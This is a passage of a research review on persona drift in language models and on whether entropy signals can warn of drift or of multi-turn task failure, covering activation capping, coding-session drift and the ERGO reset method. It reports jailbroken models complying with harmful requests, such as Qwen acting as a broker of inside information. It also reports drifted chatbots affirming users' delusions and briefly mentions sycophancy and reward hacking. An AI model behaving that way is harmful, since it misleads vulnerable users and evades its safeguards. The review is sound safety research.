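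Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 simulated users. Each of the three tested models had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each simulator on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing. They drifted more in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and this happened with every simulator.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model gave assistant-like replies to requests for checklists or technical explanations, and less assistant-like replies to messages that disclosed distress or pressed it about its inner experience. A therapy-like conversation may therefore keep a model away from the assistant persona because each new message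 has that effect, without any build-up over time. This explanation is hard to separate from gradual build-up, since users write each message in response to the conversation so far.

The shift can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information. After the user asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, the model's replies returned to the assistant range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated samples, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

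Distance from the assistant does not alone determine whether a reply is harmful. In the experiment that assigned roles and then asked harmful questions, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Roles near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The evidence that gradual drift also leads to harmful replies comes from a few conversations. In one, Qwen at first hedged when a user suggested that it was conscious. After the user pushed back repeatedly and mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

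Lu and colleagues then tested whether keeping a model near the assistant end would prevent such replies. Their method, activation capping, limits how far the activations can move away. If h is the activation at a token, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest permitted position, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v and raises the position to 5. A position that is already above 5 doesn't change.

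Capping several adjacent layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When the researchers replayed the drifting conversations with the same user messages, the capped models no longer encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. They replayed only a handful, so it is unclear how often capping would prevent harm in long conversations.

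### Long coding sessions

Coding kept models close to the assistant persona in these simulated conversations, but Ding and colleagues found drift in much longer, real coding sessions. They collected 57 sessions between people and coding agents, cut off copies of them at various points, and at each point asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0, for naming a favourite without hedging, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences.

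The researchers also asked the same questions after filler text with the same length and structure as the real session. They define the drift gap as the score after filler minus the score after the session. A positive gap means the session moved the model away from the assistant character.

In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session of 9,643 agent steps and answered five questions about coding and about themselves. For the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of +1.00 but was tested at only one point. Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

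The gap can be near zero for different reasons. Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept disclaiming preferences, scoring about 2.6 both with and without the session. Claude Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely even after filler, scoring about 0.9 in both conditions, so the session had little left to change. The scoring is based on the assumption that the default assistant disclaims opinions, which may not be how every model is intended to behave.

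The sessions affected tone and expressed preferences far more than stated identity. Among six models that drifted, the gap averaged 0.61 on questions about coding and 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" The test question about the tutor's role would therefore probably miss most of this drift.

The gap appeared sooner in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of +0.68 after one agent step. The gap became clear by step 5 for Haiku 4.5 and between steps 5 and 25 for Sonnet 4.6. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Coding agents periodically replace old context with a summary, but this did not reset the drift. The average change across 169 such replacements was −0.03.

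Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions produced about the same shift as the original ones, so the models seem to respond to the general kind of text more than to the history of a particular collaboration. The main session came from Claude, so for models from other companies, the comparison tests how they react to another model's behaviour, not how far they would drift in their own sessions.

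Newer models are not consistently more stable. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, the largest in the study. The gap was +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

### Models in conversation with each other

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines conversations with no human user. Two models, or two copies of the same model, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers in which similar texts get similar numbers. They then subtracted each topic's average embedding so that differences between topics would not dominate the results.

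When copies of the same model debated, their conversations began in a region common to all models and moved toward a region characteristic of that model. The researchers call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states that physical systems settle into. They found similar regions when they gave the debaters neutral roles and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

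The study's main measure of separation between the regions is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies around their own centre. The score is above 1 even when the regions overlap completely, and two identical regions score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way toward the region its partner reached when debating a copy of itself. On a scale where 0 means no movement toward that region and 1 means the full distance, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku did when debating its own copy. On average, two different models ended 24 percent closer together than after debating their own copies, so they remained distinguishable.

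In 2025, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that more than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy matched the other's positive tone and slightly intensified it, so the tone became more positive with each turn. A human user could interrupt such a loop by changing the subject.

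### How far the measures agree

The studies differ in what they count as drift as well as in how they produced their conversations.

| Study | Conversations | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 rounds between two chatbots | Programs that check test answers | The model follows its own prompt less and its partner's more |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 102 rounds with fixed user messages | Judge ratings, personality test, word patterns | An assigned role fades toward the default |
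| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 turns with simulated users | Position of activations on an axis | The model leaves the default in therapy and philosophy |
| Ding and colleagues | Real coding sessions | Judge scores on test answers | Tone shifts early and then levels off |
| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | 20-turn debates between models | Embeddings of replies | Replies approach a region typical of the model |

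Different measures can give different results even for the same model. In Lu and colleagues' simulated coding conversations, Qwen 3 32B stayed within the assistant range. In all 57 of Ding and colleagues' real sessions, its judge scores showed drift, with an average gap of 0.47. The real sessions were much longer, and questions about preferences may reveal a change that does not appear in replies about code.

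Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen by pushing its activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. The position on the axis recovered, but the judge scores did not. This seems to conflict with the success of activation capping, but the two experiments differed in method and in what they measured. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once, and they counted harmful replies. Ding and colleagues changed only one layer and scored expressed preferences.

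Judge models can also disagree with each other. For Claude Sonnet 5, Ding and colleagues got an average gap of +0.17 from one judge and −0.12 from another, with a combined estimate of +0.04 from five judges. The judges agreed more closely on models that drifted more. On 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, two of them gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82. The large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the small average drift in Sonnet 5.

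Simple measurements sometimes detect changes that a judge score misses. When a request called for a bare answer with no introduction, Opus 4.1 typically wrote nearly eight times as much after the main coding session as after filler, but its drift gap was close to zero. Embeddings can have the opposite problem, because they change with a reply's content and wording even if the model's character stays the same.

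Much of the evidence also rests on simulated users. Only the coding sessions came from people doing their own work, and the tested models read transcripts of those sessions that other systems had largely written. Lu and colleagues had people check that their simulated conversations looked natural, but no distressed person took part. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used some real questions but shuffled them, so the user never responded to what the model had written. A real user may change the subject after two turns or keep going for three weeks, as Allan Brooks did.

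### Drift that levels off

In many of these conversations, the model eventually settled into a fairly steady way of responding. The evidence is strongest for the coding sessions, because Ding and colleagues took measurements throughout and could not detect a sustained rise in drift in any of the 57 sessions. When assigned roles faded, the model reverted to the default assistant. The debates between models are less conclusive, because a conversation that appears settled at turn 20 might still have changed by turn 40.

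A model's persona can still change after it has settled. Ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back from its role as an information broker. In the coding sessions, a reminder of about 78 tokens raised most models' scores to near the maximum. Part of the reminder told the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted at least 20 more turns. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, so it probably makes any model answer in a certain style rather than specifically undoing drift.

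The timing of drift limits how much warning is possible. A role that fades over 102 rounds leaves many turns for a warning, while the early shifts in the coding sessions leave few. Once a model has settled into a different character, its replies may be as predictable as before, so any rise in entropy could occur only during the transition.

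## Should uncertainty rise or fall before a persona gives way?

Whether uncertainty should rise or fall depends on how the persona changes. If an old and a new character compete, uncertainty should rise while both are plausible and fall once one has won. If the conversation is settling into a fixed pattern, uncertainty should fall. If an equally settled new character abruptly replaces the old one, uncertainty need not change. For example, all ten replies from Fraile Navarro's faulty agent gave the name Claude. A monitor that reacts only to sharp rises, as *ERGO* does, could catch competition between characters but would miss a conversation settling into a pattern or an abrupt change of character.

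### Two characters in competition

Suppose that before each reply a model in effect picks one of two characters, such as a maths tutor or a general assistant, and writes the whole reply in that character. If Z is the hidden choice, the entropy of the reply has two parts:

H(reply) = H(reply | Z) + I(reply; Z).

H(reply | Z) is the average entropy of the characters' replies, weighted by how likely each character is. I(reply; Z) is the extra entropy that comes from not knowing which character will speak. It can't exceed the entropy of the choice of character, which is at most 1 bit for two characters. This is derived from an assumption about how the model works, not from experiments.

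| Probability of the new character | Most that competition can add to a reply | Per token, over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.005 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.002 bits |

The per-token figures follow because the entropies at successive tokens add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole reply. Even eight equally likely characters could add only 3 bits, or 0.015 bits per token. An average over the reply would almost certainly hide an increase this small.

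A change of style can still move the average through the other part of the formula. If the tutor's replies have an average entropy of 0.8 bits per token and the assistant's have 1.0, raising the assistant's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.08 bits per token, 16 times the most that competition could add. The average would also keep rising after the probability passed 0.5 instead of peaking there, and it would fall if the new character wrote more predictably than the old one.

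A fixed test question about the model's role removes most of the entropy that comes from style, because each character has essentially one answer once the software groups replies by meaning. H(answer | Z) is then close to zero, so nearly all the entropy of the answers comes from the choice of character. It rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, then falls back to 0.47. But if the model blends its characters, for example by becoming a slightly warmer tutor in every reply, it makes no hidden choice between them, and entropy may not rise.

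Some experiments suggest that models do weigh one persona against another. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as, say, a narcissist would. They then asked the model whether it would say a new statement, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The probability p of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve:

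log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α).

N is the number of earlier exchanges, b sets the starting odds, γ sets how strongly each exchange counts, and α makes later exchanges count for less. When the researchers also pushed the model's activations toward or away from the persona, the curve shifted sideways. The formula's predictions of the curve's halfway point had a correlation of 0.97 with the results.

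For a yes-or-no answer, entropy can be calculated directly from p, although Bigelow and colleagues did not study it. The table uses made-up values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5.

| Earlier exchanges | Probability of the persona's answer | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.13 bits |
| 16 | 12% | 0.53 bits |
| 36 | 27% | 0.84 bits |
| 64 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 100 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 144 | 88% | 0.53 bits |

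An alarm set at 0.5 bits would sound by exchange 16, 48 exchanges before the new persona becomes the more likely one. This is about the best case for early warning, because the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves and every one pointed the same way. They also fitted the formula to averages over many questions. An average of 50 percent could mean that the model gives "Yes" a 50 percent probability on every question, with 1 bit of entropy on each, or that it is certain to answer "Yes" on half the questions and "No" on the other half, with no entropy. In the second case, a monitor that used one question would show a sudden switch.

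Entropy can also rise too late to give warning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of 1,000 random numbers centred on 300, followed by numbers centred on 700. The model's predictions moved quickly to the new centre, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Entropy therefore rose and then fell, as the competition account predicts, but only after the input had changed. If a user suddenly starts pressing a chatbot about its inner life, a similar rise would give warning only if the chatbot stayed in character for a few more turns.

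### Settling into a pattern

A model's own text tends to make its next words more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) tracks the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and finds that it often shrinks as a model writes. This happens even when the task is to produce random strings, which have no meaning to narrow the choices. Replacing some of the model's text with unexpected content of the same length raised the branching factor again. Models trained to be assistants had a much lower branching factor throughout and returned to low values faster after the replacement.

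Conversations between models show a similar trend over many turns. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measures how many extra bytes a compression program needs to store each new stretch of a transcript after storing everything before it. Later stretches needed fewer bytes for their length, so they repeated more of what the models had already written. This measures only the finished text, and a transcript can become repetitive without a matching change in the model's probabilities.

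*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* suggests that without a human partner, a model's character may converge on whatever its training reinforced most. Falling entropy would be consistent with this kind of drift, but equally consistent with a tutor settling into an effective routine with a student, so a fall is hard to use as an alarm. An operator would need to know how fast entropy normally falls in healthy conversations of the same kind and length.

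### The uncertainty collapse proposal

Phan (2026), in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, proposes that token-level entropy and semantic entropy can diverge. Suppose a model that doesn't know whether a study exists begins with "The study was published in 2019 and found". The model is now unlikely to admit doubt, so token-level entropy falls after a brief spike. Sampling the whole reply again might produce a different invented study, so semantic entropy stays high. Phan argues that this process underlies fabrication, sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted).

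This is a hypothesis whose core predictions Phan describes as untested, and the graph of the two entropies diverging is a sketch. Some of the supporting evidence comes from Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, who had more than 30 language models play 55,000 decision games. Without step-by-step reasoning, several models gave early evidence far more weight than later evidence. That supports the idea that models commit early, but it does not show the two entropies separating. The narrowing in random strings also means that falling token-level entropy does not by itself indicate fabrication.

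The proposal is also harder to apply to long conversations, because the result depends on where the sampling starts. If an operator samples ten replies to the user's latest message, the model's earlier statements are in the input for all ten. After ChatGPT had spent days telling Allan Brooks that his mathematics was real, ten samples of its next reply would probably have agreed, and both entropies would have been low. To reveal the original uncertainty, an operator would have to restart the conversation from an early turn and simulate what the user would have written each time.

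### Slowing down before a tipping point

The predictions so far concern the level of uncertainty. Ecologists and climate scientists often watch fluctuations instead, looking for critical slowing down. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after each push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball returns more slowly. It strays further, which raises the variance, and its position changes less from one moment to the next, which raises the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive values). *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) lists rising variance and autocorrelation among the signals that many systems share as they approach an abrupt change.

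In the standard model, which Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, also use, the system returns to rest at a rate r. For measurements taken one time unit apart,

autocorrelation = e^(−r), variance = s² / 2r,

where s is the strength of the random pushes. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and variance grows tenfold. At the tipping point r reaches zero and nothing pulls the system back. For a persona, the push might be an odd message from the user, and a weakening persona would take more turns to recover from each one.

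Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a change. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a ball in a bowl that narrows while its rim stays at the same height. The steeper sides return the ball faster, so both measures fall, but the ball has less far to travel to escape. Halving the width has the same effect on the risk of escape as running the process four times as fast. In 5,000 simulations of an animal population losing territory, both measures fell by more than half, and no population lasted beyond 871 time units. But if the bowl also deepens as it narrows, the same falls mean that the system has become safer. If the bowl flattens as it narrows, the two effects can cancel and produce no clear signal. A chatbot whose replies are becoming steadily more uniform could therefore be getting either more stable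 or easier to push out of its persona.

Some transitions give no warning because the system does not lose stability beforehand. A single large disturbance can push it into a different state, which *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) calls noise-induced tipping. A jailbreak prompt that works on the first turn is comparable. A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly for it to keep up. Even when a system does lose stability first, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in complex systems the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point.

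Warning signs may arrive after the transition they are meant to predict. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly disturbed a laser and timed its response as they changed the power supplied to it. Individual responses near the threshold for emitting light varied so much that the researchers had to average over many disturbances. When they raised the power steadily, the laser responded most slowly after passing the threshold, and raising the power faster moved this point further past the threshold.

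### Does a conversation meet the conditions?

The first four rows of the table list the conditions that Ashwin and colleagues give for critical slowing down to be a reliable warning. The last row comes from *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*.

| Condition | In a long conversation |
|---|---|
| Outside pressure changes much more slowly than the system recovers | A user can change approach in one message |
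| Random disturbances are small | One message can move the model a long way |
| There are enough data to estimate the recovery rate | Twenty turns give only twenty noisy values |
| The trend continues until the tipping point | The user may change the subject |
| The slowing is visible in the quantity being measured | Average token-level entropy mostly reflects wording and topic |

Most conversations don't meet several of these conditions. For instance, readings along the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Autocorrelation is also hard to estimate from a short conversation. With 20 turns and a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.19, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.8 could easily be chance.

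High autocorrelation is normal in conversations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) measures it for 66 turn-by-turn quantities in 202 conversations between people and language models. Values ranged from 0.057, for the speed at which the text's embedding changes, to 0.928, for running totals. Only a rise within a conversation could therefore count as a warning. Testing for a rise is hard because neighbouring turns are not independent. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, 20 turns carry about as much information about an average as seven independent ones.

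Recovery is easier to measure directly in a chatbot than in a laser or a lake, because an operator can copy the conversation, send the copies different off-topic or provocative messages, and count how many turns each takes to return to its usual behaviour. This test would require far more computation than reading entropy from live replies, and it would still assume that the persona has a resting state to return to.

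The closest test on dialogue used conversations between people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) analysed 652 Wikipedia discussions of at least ten turns, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. Its measures included how far successive messages differed in vocabulary and how far the speakers attached different emotions to the same words. The variance of both fell more steeply before an attack than in civil discussions, although theory predicted that it would rise before an attack. The average trend in variance over the last five turns (Kendall's correlation) was −0.33 before attacks and −0.13 in civil discussions for vocabulary, and −0.20 and −0.05 for emotional meaning.

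Litchiowong suggests that variance had peaked earlier and was falling as the discussions settled into hostility. Critical speeding up would also produce this fall, so the result does not clearly favour either account. However, the autocorrelation of vocabulary differences rose slightly before attacks, as critical slowing down predicts.

The signals were too weak to identify individual discussions. Given the first 60 percent of each discussion, a classifier based on toxicity, sentiment and vocabulary had an AUROC of about 0.55, and adding measures of slowing down raised it to at most 0.63. The emotional measure also used each speaker's later messages, which a live monitor would not have. In 1,169 Reddit discussions, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

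A real tipping point should also show hysteresis, meaning that recovery takes more than undoing the last bit of pressure. In one version of Litchiowong's mathematical model, cooperation collapses when strain rises above 1.27 but returns only when it falls below 0.73. Qwen returned to the assistant range after ordinary questions, but this doesn't show whether returning was harder than leaving. Until that is tested, it is unclear whether personas have tipping points in this sense.

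### Entropy measured across personas

*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (Shigemura, 2025) appears to measure entropy during a persona's collapse. Shigemura started ChatGPT with strings of random characters and fed its texts back into later prompts over 152 cycles. The paper describes a recurring sequence in which calm prose becomes more intense, breaks into fragments and then recovers. In its worked example, entropy rises from 0.65 to 0.81, peaks at 1.03 during the collapse and then falls to 0.69.

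Shigemura defines the collapse stage partly by an entropy more than one standard deviation above average, so the peak is not evidence that entropy predicts collapse. The definition also includes fragmented writing, which may be in character for an experimental poet. The entropy is calculated by grouping embeddings of the text, not from the model's token probabilities. Shigemura reports that different settings for the embedding and grouping software can shift the values by 0.15, almost as much as the first rise in the example.

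The paper also describes its experiment inconsistently. It gives the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 1.0 in another, and the period of data collection as both 14 months and two months. Of the three personas it describes, the one at the chaotic end of its scale has the lowest word entropy, at 7.2 bits compared with 7.5 and 7.8. The study therefore doesn't support either a rise or a fall in uncertainty before a persona gives way.

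A better-controlled experiment compares personas but doesn't follow them over time. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write text under eight personas and then read each text under the same persona or a different one. Average token-level entropy was lower when the personas matched than when they differed, and lowest when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the version of the model without assistant training.

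Surprise is part of the explanation. The model internally represents how unlikely each incoming token was, and output entropy changed when the researchers altered this representation. The topic of the model's answer to an open-ended prompt was also largely set before the first word, and entropy rose when the researchers made the answer begin on another topic.

These results suggest that whether uncertainty rises or falls depends on which persona is giving way. A default assistant that drifts into the role of a mystic should become slightly more uncertain. A vampire or a Socratic tutor that fades into the default assistant should become less uncertain, so that operator's alarm would have to detect a fall. In either case, the mismatch between earlier replies in one character and new ones in another could temporarily raise uncertainty. These are inferences from single snapshots, and Asvin G.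 and Lindsey did not test them on drifting conversations.

Gradual drift may also produce less surprise than a sudden mismatch, because a drifting model's context is mostly its own text, to which it assigned high probability when generating it. In a related comparison, the largest models' average entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on their own text than on other models' text, while models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference. A persona that changes in small, unsurprising steps might therefore never cause a visible rise in uncertainty. A test on a small model could also miss an effect that exists in a large one.

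## Does changing uncertainty predict failures in ordinary multi-turn tasks?

Changing uncertainty has so far been a weak predictor of ordinary task failures. Restarting a conversation when entropy jumps seems to improve results, but the benefit may come from the restart rather than its timing. Forecasts that use other signals do better a few turns ahead, though they were tested on data in which failure is very common. The most direct test of entropy used long research tasks, and readings taken halfway through were little better than chance. All these studies concern wrong answers and failed tasks, not persona drift.

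### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Models do worse on a task when the user explains it over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first version May 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split each instruction from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend named Josh made on his house. The user later says that Josh paid $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs, and that the value rose by 150 percent. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

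Models performed 39 percent worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that got all the pieces as a list in one prompt kept 95 percent of their original performance. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

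Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer before they have enough information and then rely too heavily on what they wrote. If a model guesses the sale price of Josh's house at turn 2, the guess stays in its input for the rest of the conversation. Persona drift may involve similar feedback, but a model can get Josh's profit wrong without any change in its character. The drop in performance also appeared in conversations of only two turns, which leaves little time for a warning. The study used simulated users and tasks with checkable solutions, so it doesn't show whether performance also drops in open-ended conversations.

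Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain part of that drop. Training can remove much of the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks given in pieces from 44.7 to 71.7 percent, so the figure for the newest models could be well below 33 percent.

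### How ERGO resets a conversation

*ERGO*, released in October 2025, tries to detect when a model is getting lost and then gives it a fresh start. After each reply, the software takes these steps:

1. It averages the token-level entropy over the reply and subtracts the previous turn's average.
2. If the rise exceeds a threshold, it asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
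3. It gives this prompt to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the conversation.
4. It continues the conversation from the new prompt and reply, leaving out the model's earlier replies.

In the house problem, a reset after the third message would produce one question that includes the purchase price and the cost of repairs. The fresh copy would receive this question without any sale price the model had guessed earlier.

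The researchers set a threshold for each model using about 80 examples from a set of maths problems. They based it on the model's usual accuracy, without checking which turns came before failures. GPT-4.1 solves about 90 percent of these problems when given each one in full, so its threshold was the 90th percentile of its entropy rises. For the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, they used the 65th percentile. On the calibration examples, the alarm would therefore sound on about 10 percent of GPT-4.1's turns and 35 percent of Llama's, whether or not the model was going wrong. They used the same thresholds for every task.

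The table gives average scores out of 100 on five of the six tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one prompt | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Task in pieces | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| An extra final message repeats all the pieces | 57.7 | 66.3 |
| *ERGO* | 71.8 | 75.6 |

*ERGO* nearly closes the gap for both models and does better than repeating the pieces. Its individual task scores for GPT-4o average 74.1 instead of 75.6, which makes little difference to the comparison.

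### Do the gains come from the entropy alarm?

*ERGO* reports how much performance improved, but not how often a jump in entropy came before a failure. The main experiment can't show this because resetting a conversation changes the outcome that the jump was supposed to predict. Researchers would have to let conversations run without resets, then count how many jumps were followed by failures and how many failures had a jump beforehand.

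The reported number of resets also seems too small to explain some of the gains. GPT-4o received about 51 pieces for every reset. Since a task has about six pieces, at most roughly 12 percent of its conversations could have had a reset. Even if every reset raised a score from 0 to 100, the average would rise by only 12 points, but the reported gain is 24.

| Model | Pieces per reset | Largest share of conversations with a reset | Gain in average score |
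|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 12% | 24 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 16% | 21 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 21% | 28 points |
| Phi-4 | 7 | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 100% | 22 points |

The shares are approximate because *ERGO* gives only averages across tasks. But the gains are about the same size whether resets were rare or frequent, which would be unexpected if resets caused them. This may be because *ERGO* took its scores without resets from Laban and colleagues instead of running that condition, so any other difference between the two experiments would also count as a gain.

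A comparison with other reset rules avoids this problem, because the researchers ran all the rules themselves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks with 50 questions each, resetting on entropy jumps, at random, or after every five pieces. On the database task, the entropy rule gained 40 points and the fixed schedule gained 26. But the entropy rule also reset 96 times, compared with 44 for the fixed schedule, so its advantage could come from resetting more often. However, when the researchers lowered the entropy threshold to zero, the model reset more often and performed the same or worse.

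The evidence that the entropy rule times resets well is stronger on the task of writing API calls. The rule gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 8.5 and random resets gained 4.5, both with more resets. These differences are small for a test of this size. If three runs of 50 questions count as 150 independent trials, the standard error of the difference between two rules is about 6 points.

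Llama's alarm sounded about once every five pieces, or roughly once per task. An alarm that sounds in nearly every conversation can't identify which ones will fail, although it could still indicate a good moment to restart.

Restarting a conversation can help even without a warning signal, because it removes the model's earlier mistakes from its input. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), performance on maths problems given in pieces partly recovered when the researchers left out the model's past replies. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong.

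*ERGO* ruled out one simple explanation for the alarms, that entropy jumps just because replies get longer. For Phi-4, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in length was −0.01, and the ordinary correlation was −0.08. But entropy may still jump when the kind of reply changes, such as when a model stops asking questions and starts writing code, even if the code is correct. Phi-4 and GPT-4o both had thresholds at the 90th percentile on maths problems, yet over all five tasks Phi-4's alarm went off about seven times as often as GPT-4o's. *ERGO* attributes Phi-4's frequent alarms to confusion on harder tasks, but differences in how the two models write code, captions and API calls could also cause them.

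### Does confidence rise with information?

A rise in uncertainty is easier to interpret if uncertainty normally falls as a model learns more about a task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested whether it does. They gave four Llama and Qwen models clues to a hidden object or city, one per turn, and asked for a best guess each time. They also used two sets of quiz questions whose clues become easier. After each guess, they measured confidence in several ways:

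- They asked the model to state how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- They sampled several answers and computed the share that matched the guess.
- They asked whether the guess was true and read the probability of a "true" answer.
- They asked whether the clues were sufficient to rule out every other answer, and read the probability of "true" again.

Agreement between samples is the measure closest to semantic entropy, but it often did not rise steadily as clues accumulated. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, Kendall's correlation between turn number and agreement was only 0.03. On the quiz questions, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 across the four models. Asking whether the clues were sufficient usually worked best, with a correlation of 0.82 for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game.

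Agreement between samples can stay flat because a useful clue sometimes lowers it. For example, a model may name the same famous city in every sample after one vague clue, then give varied guesses when a second clue rules that city out. Uncertainty would rise even though the conversation is going well, and a monitor like *ERGO* might flag the rise as confusion.

Confidence can also change just because the conversation is longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with a placebo, an exchange that added a turn but no information. In one example, the question "Is this a valid hint?" was answered "Yes." The table shows three of the results as percentages.

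| Model and game | Measure | Before | After placebo | After real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, objects | Agreement between samples | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, cities | Guess is true | 52 | 67 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Clues are sufficient | 14 | 3 | 28 |

In the first row, about three-quarters of the rise after a real clue also occurred after a placebo, compared with half in the second row. Across 40 combinations of model, game and measure, confidence changed significantly in 27 cases after a real clue and in 18 after a placebo. The question about sufficient clues best distinguished real clues from placebos, since confidence usually fell or stayed about the same after a placebo.

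A test of entropy as a warning of persona drift would need a similar control. If entropy rises over 20 turns with a distressed user, the rise may reflect only the length of the conversation, so researchers should compare it with the change over 20 turns of neutral conversation.

The study did not test whether confidence predicts later failure. In these games, the models were about as accurate when they received the clues over several turns as when they read a summary, with an average difference of less than one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the games need no complicated arithmetic.

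### Predicting failure from earlier replies

The quality of recent replies gives some indication of how a conversation will continue. Pendyala's 2026 preprint *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* uses conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A classifier uses the text of each message and reply to estimate the probability that the reply fails each of seven criteria, such as relevance, consistency and completeness. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of failed criteria.

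Pendyala combines three features of the recent turns into an instability index:

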